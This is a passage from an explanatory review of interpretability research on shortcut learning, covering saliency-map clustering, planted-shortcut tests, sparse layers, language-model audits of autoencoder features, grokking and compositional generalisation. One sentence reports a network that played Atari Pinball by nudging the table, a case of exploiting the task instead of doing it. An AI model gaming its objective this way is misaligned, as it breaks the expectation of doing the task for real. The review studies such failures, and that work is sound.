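CFKD had the highest average accuracy across the four groups on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. On the remaining dataset, a version of the cancer data, it left that average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. P-ClArC's gains were generally smaller, but it improved both measures on every dataset.

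Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, partly because of the study's design. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain on pictures that the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender had no unseen pictures to spare, so they reused 32 of the training pictures, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there were almost no errors to learn from. With the follicle collection, they could use 93 pictures per group, and the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of the five. The method seems to depend more on having enough counterexamples than on the kind of cue.

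However, CFKD had help that the others lacked. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. A person might judge smiles as well as that network, but a specialist would need a long time to judge thousands of edited tissue samples. The paper that introduced CFKD also has a first author named Bender, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

For the artificially skewed datasets, the 200 pictures used to choose settings included only two from each rare group. Accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which made it hard to tell a good setting from a lucky one. RR-ClArC's results were especially erratic. In one case, it scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with estimated labels that were almost identical to them.

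To estimate the labels, Delzer and Bender used a program that arranges pictures by the similarity of their saliency maps, hoping it would group the pictures on which the network uses the cue. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the pictures and outlined the groups by hand. Even though they knew which cue they were looking for, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average on the follicle data fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

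## Can interpretability find a spurious correlation that nobody suspected?

Researchers can swap a background or penalise reliance on a watermark only if they already suspect that cue. Otherwise, they don't know which counterexamples to collect or which concept vector to train. They have to look at what the network responds to and notice a cue that shouldn't matter for the task.

### Clustering saliency maps

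In the best-known success of this kind, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, showed that an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag. The usual test scores did not reveal this. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a network that exploited the padding around its training images and another that played Atari Pinball by nudging the table.

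A bright patch in the corner of a single saliency map is easy to dismiss as noise, so the team used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to compare the maps of many pictures. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes the workflow.

1. Run the network on every picture in a dataset.
2. Make a saliency map for each decision with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the units according to their contributions.
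3. Sort the maps into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Plot the maps so that similar ones lie close together, and inspect the groups.

For the third step, a program measures how similar each pair of maps is and puts the results in a matrix W. A diagonal matrix D contains each map's total similarity to the others. In its simplest form, the clustering uses the matrix

L = D − W

Suppose that two of four maps highlight the horse and the other two highlight the bottom left corner. Maps in the same pair have a similarity of 1, and maps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Two of them are small, which suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs show which maps belong together. (Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only rescales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.)

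A person who looks at the pictures in the "corner" group will probably see the tag, even if nobody suspected it beforehand. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated because someone still has to recognise the tag and know that it has nothing to do with horses.

A tag that is always in the same corner is also easy to find by clustering saliency maps, because its maps are similar. Grass takes up a different area in every photograph, so its maps may not form a group. Delzer and Bender tried to recover group labels by clustering saliency maps and rarely succeeded, even though they knew the cue. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcut learning, still lists SpRAy as a detection method.

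### A test with planted shortcuts

A few successes don't show how often such methods miss a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, to classify X-rays of knees, and to recognise dog breeds. They gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

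They then checked that the network had taken the bait. For the tag, they used pictures without it that the network had assigned to some other class, added the tag, and measured how many switched to the class that had carried the tag in training:

spurious score = (pictures that switch when the tag is added) / (pictures tested)

If 180 of 200 pictures switched, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

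They tested four kinds of saliency map. The first shows the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers.

The table uses the structural similarity index to compare the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The index is 1 for identical images and far below 0.1 for random ones. All the pictures contain the tag, but only the reliant networks use it.

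| Map | Bone age, reliant | Bone age, clean | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps did mark the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network didn't. On dogs, the plain gradient of the clean network was even closer to the ideal map than that of the reliant one. Anyone who took a bright tag as proof of a shortcut would have raised a false alarm. (The clean networks may have responded to the tag slightly, since a score below 0.1 shows only that it rarely changed the answer.)

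An investigator with no tagged pictures would have to notice something odd in the maps of ordinary ones. Adebayo and colleagues compared how a network that relied on the tag and a clean network explained the same untagged X-rays of hands. The two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps. An investigator usually couldn't see that difference, because they would have just one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

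None of the maps reliably exposed reliance on the blurred background. A saliency map shows where the evidence is, so even a perfect one would highlight the background without showing that its sharpness matters rather than its content. TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, also had trouble detecting blur, even when blur was the chosen concept. It did detect the tag and the stripes, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps.

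The third type of explanation ranks training pictures by their influence on the network's loss for a given picture. When a network relied on a planted signal, more of the top-ranked pictures contained it, even when the signal was blur. But the pictures with the signal all belonged to one class, so the ranking also had many examples of the "right" class at the top, which made it look reassuring.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them had been told about possible spurious signals. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

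| Explanation | Not told, clean | Not told, reliant | Told, clean | Told, reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew what to look for and had TCAV rejected the reliant network. The explanations gave the others some help, since SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered their rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3, while their rating of the clean one stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would need a clearer warning.

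The study covers only image networks, and each of its shortcuts belongs to a single class. A search that compares maps across a whole dataset, as SpRAy does, might also have done better than people looking at individual explanations.

### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

Adebayo had already led a more basic test of saliency maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change if researchers replace the weights with random numbers. A linear classifier's gradient map, for example, is its list of weights, so it changes when they do. In a deep network, the researchers randomised the weights one layer at a time, or cumulatively until none of the trained weights were left.

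Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, lists guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM as the ones that failed. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels. This should also change the map if it depends on what the network learned.

This may help explain the results for guided backpropagation in the table of saliency maps. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a tag the network relied on, but it also marked the tag strongly when the network ignored it. A method that mostly traced the striking edges in a picture would mark the tag in either case.

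Not all saliency methods fail in this way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized.

Even the case against guided backpropagation is weaker than it first looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects, such as a shape and a digit, in one picture, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. The original result therefore depended partly on the pictures, because when a picture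 contains only one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both follow its outline.

These tests set only a minimum standard, because a map can change completely with the weights and still fail to point to a shortcut, as the plain gradient did in Adebayo and colleagues' later experiments.

### When the cue has no name

All these methods rely on a person recognising the cue when they see it. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that they will. It searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to classify an image confidently with the rest hidden. Classifiers remained accurate with over 90% of each image masked, although the remaining pixels often showed nothing a person could recognise. The paper uses the term "overinterpretation" for confident predictions based on regions without meaningful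 features.

A doctor would spot the problem if the few pixels showed a ruler next to a skin lesion, but wouldn't recognize anything in a scatter of pixels. The scattered pixels may still follow a real pattern in the dataset, in which case the network will also do well on the usual test set.

However, a masked picture is unlike anything in normal use. A few pixels can be sufficient on their own and still not decide the answer when the whole picture is visible, because other sets of pixels might be sufficient too. Averaging several networks and hiding random parts of the input during training each made the remaining pixels more meaningful, but neither solved the problem.

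### Fewer features to inspect

Researchers can search the features that a network combines into its answer instead of searching pixels, but there are usually too many for a person to inspect. The last layer of a ResNet-50, for example, uses 2,048 features for each class, most with small weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaced that layer with one that uses only about 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet.

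They fit the new layer by adding a penalty to its prediction error, known as the elastic net:

λ [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ β² + α × Σ |β| ]

Here β stands for the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The second part, which penalizes absolute values, makes the layer sparse. Shrinking a weight that is already near zero barely lowers its square but lowers its absolute value as fast as before, so a weight that barely reduces the error becomes exactly zero.

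The sparse layer reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary layer. With only the ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, and without those ten it fell to 10.8%. The ordinary layer scored 58.5% with only its top ten and 55.2% without them, so someone who checked only those features could easily miss a shortcut among the others.

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understood the sparse layer better than the ordinary one. They showed people pictures of five features for an unnamed class, with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs the network scored highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

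The method also revealed a problem that others had missed. An earlier team had retrained a BERT classifier to stop it treating comments about religions or nationalities as toxic. Wong and colleagues looked at the words that activated its features and found that it now treated the same words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment changed the sparse classifier's answer to "non-toxic" in 74.4% of cases. The original classifier made the same mistake in 62.2% of cases, so the fault was also in the network people were using. Researchers already had reason to watch these words, but they had not expected the effect to reverse.

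Wong and colleagues showed people ImageNet pictures that strongly activated a feature, then asked what the pictures had in common and whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They drew the pictures from two classes because pictures from a single class have too much in common. People identified a chain-link fence as a cue for "ballplayer" and water as a cue for "snorkel". Adding these cues to other pictures changed the sparse network's classification as predicted, but changed the ordinary network's classification only in some cases. A sparse network may therefore rely on a cue more heavily than the ordinary network does, so researchers need to check each finding on the ordinary network.

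Examining a network's errors can also help find spurious correlations. For over 30% of the sparse network's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. When people saw that feature next to the misclassified picture, they agreed that the picture contained it about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

### A language model as inspector

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and judging which are legitimate may require expert knowledge. Fel and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge them. Their classifier had to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.

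They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of an existing X-ray network and selected the 120 features that best separated sick from healthy patients. The language model then described each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be spurious. In one version of the instructions, they asked about tubes and drains, and in the other they asked more generally about medical equipment and anything else that isn't evidence of the disease.

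The general version gave 38 features a score of at least 8. Besides drains, they included the leads of heart monitors, text printed on the image, and the black strip along its edge. Fel and colleagues used the flagged features to choose directions for their reliance penalty. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty did at least as well as training on balanced data.

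This is closer to automatic discovery than the horse example, but people helped more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The researchers knew about the drains and had arranged the data around them. The general instructions mentioned medical equipment, which includes drains. The 600 images used to find the directions were split equally between patients with and without a drain, and the team chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which also requires knowing who has one. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

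The audit also doesn't show that the classifier used every cue on the list. The language model labeled features by whether they looked irrelevant, without testing whether the classifier's answer depended on them. The presence of a monitor lead could separate sick from healthy patients in the training data and still have little effect on the classifier's output.

### Influential features that rarely accompany the class

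Chen and colleagues look for shortcuts without having anyone judge features one by one. Their transcoder circuits assign a weight to each connection between two features in a vision transformer, and the researchers can count how often both features are active in pictures of a class. They start with the feature that most influences the class score and sort the features that feed into it.

| Weight | Often active together | Rarely active together |
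|---|---|---|
| Large | "causal" | "spurious" |
| Small | "non-discriminative" | no label |

The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Graffiti had a large weight even though most pictures of freight cars don't show any. An earlier study of ImageNet had found both shortcuts, so the method can recover real ones. But the paper presents only these two classes, so it doesn't show the method finding a shortcut that wasn't already known.

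The rule also conflicts with how the same team builds its circuits, where they discount large weights between features that rarely activate together because these weights can be accidental. The search for shortcuts selects those same connections, so we should expect false alarms. To check whether graffiti affects the network's classification, someone would have to add it to pictures of other vehicles or remove it from pictures of freight cars.

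The rule would miss a shortcut that is common in the data. If most cows stand on grass, "grass" will have a large weight and will often be active with "cow", so the method will label it causal. Chen and colleagues combine three image collections to reduce bias, but cows are likely to stand on grass in all three.

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to remove a shortcut from a classifier trained on CLIP's activations for Waterbirds. They built one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. Features that appear in both circuits presumably identify the birds, so the researchers ablated the features that appeared in only one. SpLiCE, the main competitor in the table, edits only the last layer's activations and relies on people to select concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest".

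| Features ablated | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Chosen with SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Chosen with transcoder circuits | 95% | 71% |

The circuits gave the largest improvement for waterbirds on land, but both groups in the table have land backgrounds. A classifier that just answered "waterbird" more often would also do better on the waterbirds and worse on the landbirds. Results for landbirds on water would show whether this had happened. The method also requires knowing which pictures have water in the background, so it removes a suspected cue rather than discovering a new one.

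### Generating and testing suspicions about text

Automatic discovery is easier in text in one respect, because a program can check whether a sentence contains a given word or pattern. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels, proposes patterns that might be shortcuts, and writes each one as a short program that returns "true" or "false" for any text. The system then tests which patterns are associated with a label, controlling the false discovery rate, and repeats the test on held-out data.

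In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present (odds ratio 2.86). This correlation describes only the data. A network trained on these pairs might use the word as a shortcut or might ignore it.

A screening test looks for pairs that contain "never" but whose correct label is not "contradiction". If the network relies on the word, it should answer "contradiction" too often on these pairs. Suppose there are 200 of them and it does so for 60, compared with 100 of 1,000 control pairs without the word. The rates are p₁ = 0.30 and p₀ = 0.10, and the rate for both groups together is p = 160/1,200 = 0.133. The test statistic is

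z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)] = 0.20 / 0.0263 ≈ 7.6

where n₁ = 200 and n₀ = 1,000. If the word made no difference, z would exceed 1.64 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 7.6 is very unlikely to be chance. But pairs with "never" may differ from the controls in other ways. They could be more difficult, for instance, or contain more negative words in general.

In the next stage, a language model therefore edits the text to remove the pattern while trying to preserve the relation between the sentences. If the first sentence is "The committee approved the plan", the model might change the second from "The committee never approved the plan" to "The committee rejected the plan", which still contradicts the first. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the label still holds. If either check fails, the first model tries again.

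The effect of one edit is

Δp = p(contradiction | edited text) − p(contradiction | original text)

If the network's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.70, Δp would be −0.20. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if the average fall over many pairs is large enough and statistically significant.

Of ten patterns found in MNLI, this check confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. A pattern with an odds ratio of 10 failed on both networks, although it was a much stronger clue in the data than "never". In two collections of film reviews, all 13 patterns that the system could test failed. These patterns were words expressing the reviewer's opinion, and the network evidently detected the same opinion from other words.

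The check is imperfect because an edit can't keep everything else about a sentence the same. When a sentence contains several suspected patterns, the system removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern. People who reviewed 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept their original label.

UNMASK also can't determine whether a cue is spurious. In a collection of online comments, it confirmed ten patterns that affected a toxicity classifier. Six involved words for groups of people, which the classifier should not treat as toxic. But another was derogatory language, which is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Retraining the last layer with the groups defined by these patterns still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with labels supplied by people.

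The shortcuts UNMASK found in MNLI were already known. Ravuru and Srivastava chose the two networks because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so the results can be checked. But the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text that describes them. UNMASK is also limited to patterns that fit into a line of code, so it can't find shortcuts based on topic or writing style.

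### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They use this to explain the disappointing results of 2025. One evaluation they cite used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. In another evaluation, covering 500 concepts, simple prompting was better than autoencoders both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

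In all these tasks, the researchers chose the concept beforehand. This puts an autoencoder at a disadvantage, because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations and people have other ways to work with a concept they can name. Peng and colleagues contrast these tasks with a study led by Movva of what makes people click on news headlines. An autoencoder divided the headlines' representations into features, a program selected the features that predicted clicks, and a language model described them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

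They add that an unreliable feature can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has led researchers to suspect that headlines about surprise attract readers, they can label the headlines themselves and test the idea without using the autoencoder again. A feature that fails to activate on half of the relevant headlines would be too unreliable to use as a detector, but the hypothesis could still be correct.

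This works for false leads but not for cues that the autoencoder misses. If it has no feature for a shortcut, nobody will have a hypothesis to test. Most of the autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on synthetic data missed nearly all the rare directions. An autoencoder seems most likely to overlook the rare cues that an auditor would most want to find, such as a mark used by one hospital.

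The headline study also explains patterns in data rather than the behaviour of a network. To find a shortcut, researchers have to show that the network's answer depends on the feature. The null results matter here because, if steering with an autoencoder feature works poorly, intervening on that feature may be a poor test of whether the network relies on it. Editing the input avoids this problem, as long as someone can describe the feature well enough to edit it.

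Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others may find the distinction between known and unknown concepts too sharp, and that autoencoders have recently had some success with known concepts. Adebayo and colleagues' design would allow a more direct test of whether autoencoders have an advantage. One team could plant several shortcuts, some common and some rare, and give the network to others without telling them what to look for. The test would compare how many shortcuts they found using autoencoder features, ordinary units and a sparse final layer.

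## Do a network's internals show how it will generalise?

To predict how a network will generalise, researchers have to study it on familiar inputs and say what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. This question is the hardest to answer because an explanation can fit every familiar input and still be wrong about the rest. A network may also contain mechanisms that affect its answers only on unfamiliar inputs, and even a complete account of its behaviour in training would miss them.

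### A network that adds on circles

The clearest success comes from modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit is 113, then 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, an example of the delayed generalisation known as grokking.

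The finished network adds two numbers a and b in four steps.

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same with b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so each number has a position on a circle.
2. It combines the positions using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
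4. It adds up the results for several values of k.

The last step matters because one circle can't separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by eight is 14 × 8 = 112 steps around a circle of 113 steps, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by eight scores about 1.4.

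A sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the algorithm didn't explain was mostly noise.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured a restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies, and an excluded loss by removing those five and testing the network on its training pairs.

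| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | begins to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The excluded loss rises because the network's answers to its training pairs come to depend on the circles. Its performance on new pairs does not reflect this change during those 8,000 passes, because the memorised answers still interfere. Training also included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and eventually removes the memorised answers, because they need larger weights than the circles do. The network never grokked without weight decay or something similar.

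These measures show the change before test accuracy does, but they can only be computed after training, because they use the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok. The task is also so small that anyone can run the network on every possible input, so nobody had to rely on the explanation to predict behaviour they couldn't check.

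Other studies have found parts of the same result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers given as images. The language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied also represent numbers on circles, although this explained the models' addition better than their multiplication. But networks don't always learn the same algorithm, even for modular addition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn an alternative called "pizza", and that a network can run several algorithms in parallel.

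The progress measures are harder to transfer. Nanda and colleagues say theirs are specific to small networks on one task, and finding the algorithm took a lot of manual work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other mathematical operations, notes that splitting the computation into frequencies is specific to modular addition. For a larger model, researchers would need either measures that don't depend on the task or an automatic way to find each task's algorithm.

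### What a sum of familiar parts can do

Researchers can sometimes predict which tasks a network will fail when the tasks combine familiar parts in new ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied networks in which only the last layer learns and the representation stays fixed. These are kernel machines, so their answers depend on how similar a new input is to the training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld chose what they consider the best case for composition, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attributes they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

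They proved that such a network can only add up values:

f(x) = Σ_J f_J(z_J)

Here J stands for a set of attributes, and z_J for the values that input x has for them. The sum includes only those sets whose values occurred together in some training example. For inputs with two attributes, the score of a training example is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂). The last term lets the network learn any training answer. A new combination of values lacks this term, so its score is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

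Adding one value for colour and one for shape is enough for a task such as adding prices. Suppose a red circle costs 3, a blue circle 5 and a red square 6. Any such sum that fits these prices must give a blue square the price 5 + 6 − 3 = 8, which is correct if colour and shape each add a fixed amount to the price.

It isn't enough for judging whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. Training shows that A goes with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F, but that B does not go with E. A person can work out that A goes with C and D with F, but that A does not go with F or D with C. To get all four right, the network would have to give the first two pairs positive scores and the last two negative ones. But both pairs of scores have the same total:

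f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F) = f₁(A) + f₂(F) + f₁(D) + f₂(C)

No choice of values can make the total both positive and negative. More training on the same five pairs wouldn't help either.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when a sum can solve the task, training may find the wrong sum. Gradient descent tends to spread the answer over all the available terms, so part of it ends up in f₁₂, which is missing for new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They worked out its size for adding two numbers when the training set contains every pair in which at least one number is among p chosen values. (Both the chosen values and the full range must average zero.) For new pairs, the network outputs the true sum multiplied by

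m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes each number on its own. If it doesn't encode combinations at all, S is 0.5 and m is 1. Suppose S is 0.4 and the training pairs all contain a zero, so p = 1. Then m = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, and the network gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With three chosen values, m rises to 1.2/1.4 ≈ 0.86 and the answer to 6.

A shortcut bias can be more harmful. In another task, the context determines which of two features the network should use, and each feature indicates category A or B.

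| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | training |
| A | B | A | B | training |
| B | B | B | B | training |
| B | A | B | A | testing |

A network can ignore the features and answer A in context 1 and B in context 2. This rule gives the right answer in four of the six training cases and the wrong answer in both test cases. A network that uses it can still fit the training set perfectly by memorising the two exceptions. Each of Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel machines scored either 0% or 100% on the new combinations, depending on how strongly its representation encoded single attributes, pairs and complete combinations.

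They then trained ordinary deep networks, whose representations do change, on image versions of both tasks. The networks' sums for new combinations were too close to zero, as predicted, and became more accurate with larger training sets. In convolutional networks, moving two digits further apart increased S in an intermediate layer and improved the sums. On the context task with all the test combinations left out, the deep networks did worse than chance.

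Lippl and Stachenfeld's work is a modest example of predicting generalisation from a representation and a training set. In deep networks, it predicts the direction of the effects but not their exact size. They did not test large language models, and they stress that other ways of learning might escape these limits.

### More pictures or more combinations?

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tests whether a network learns to combine attributes when given enough data. The pictures vary in two labelled attributes, such as digit and colour. Each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network is trained on six of the nine combinations and has to recognise both attributes in the other three.

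ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy in recognising coloured digits fell by around 78% on new combinations. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy still fell by 60–80% when the networks had four times as many training pictures of the same combinations. Adding new combinations or more values for each attribute helped far more.

Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' activations. A linear probe, trained on all combinations, showed whether the attributes were decodable.

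| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the probe suggests that the network has learned both attributes, but it still makes many mistakes. A hypothetical layer with two units shows how this can happen.

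| Picture | Activations in layer 1 | Activations in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square (new) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 2) |

The two layers belong to different networks. In both, a classifier trained on the first three pictures would naturally call a picture blue if the first number is above 0.5. This rule works for the new picture in layer 1 but not in layer 2. Colour can still be decoded perfectly from layer 2, but the probe needs a blue square in its training data to learn how. A probe trained on all four pictures could, for instance, add a fifth of the second number to the first, which gives the red pictures scores of 0 and 0.2 and the blue ones 1 and 0.8.

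Layer 1 is linearly factored, meaning that each picture's activation vector is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. Uselis and colleagues found that such sums reproduced over 80% of the variation in real networks' activations when training was most diverse. They also proved that if a layer is perfectly factored and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, training a classifier on two combinations per value can be enough for it to get the rest right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that would be 20 of the 100 combinations.

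Greater diversity improved both the factoring and the accuracy, so the experiments alone don't show that one caused the other. To give composition a good chance, the researchers also used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network, which biases the accuracies upward.

Large pre-trained networks were partly factored. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, and both exceeded 90% on some attributes, but neither was reliable on all of them. Even a collection of 400 million captioned pictures contains few or no examples of combinations such as a "melted apple", and training on more pictures of the same kind would not fill these gaps.

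### Rules and examples

A network can also extrapolate badly because it compares a new input with whole training examples instead of using the one feature that matters. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a psychology experiment to distinguish these two strategies. In their version, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle.

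| Condition | Training examples | Learner that uses a rule | Learner that compares examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax; purple circle = fep | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax; purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax; purple diamond = fep; purple circle = fep | dax | undecided |

With partial exposure, the training examples include both diamonds and circles labelled as feps, so a rule learner ignores shape. For a learner that compares examples, the green circle matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape, so the two labels tie. Accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy with partial exposure therefore measures how far a network depends on examples. The cue-conflict condition shows which feature the network learns more easily.

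Dasgupta and colleagues used this design with film reviews, where the label was positive or negative and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". A network that had never seen "film" classified test reviews containing the word with 84% accuracy. A network that had seen it only in reviews with the opposite label scored 30.1%. Part of this drop occurred because the word was easier to learn than the sentiment. But they also tested several pairs of features in photographs of faces, and there the effect remained after they allowed for differences in how easy the features were to learn.

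More training data can make extrapolation worse. Dasgupta and colleagues trained small ResNets to recognise blond hair. When the training set included men with other hair colours but no blond men, the networks correctly classified 49.8% of blond men. When it included no men at all, the figure rose to 68.2%.

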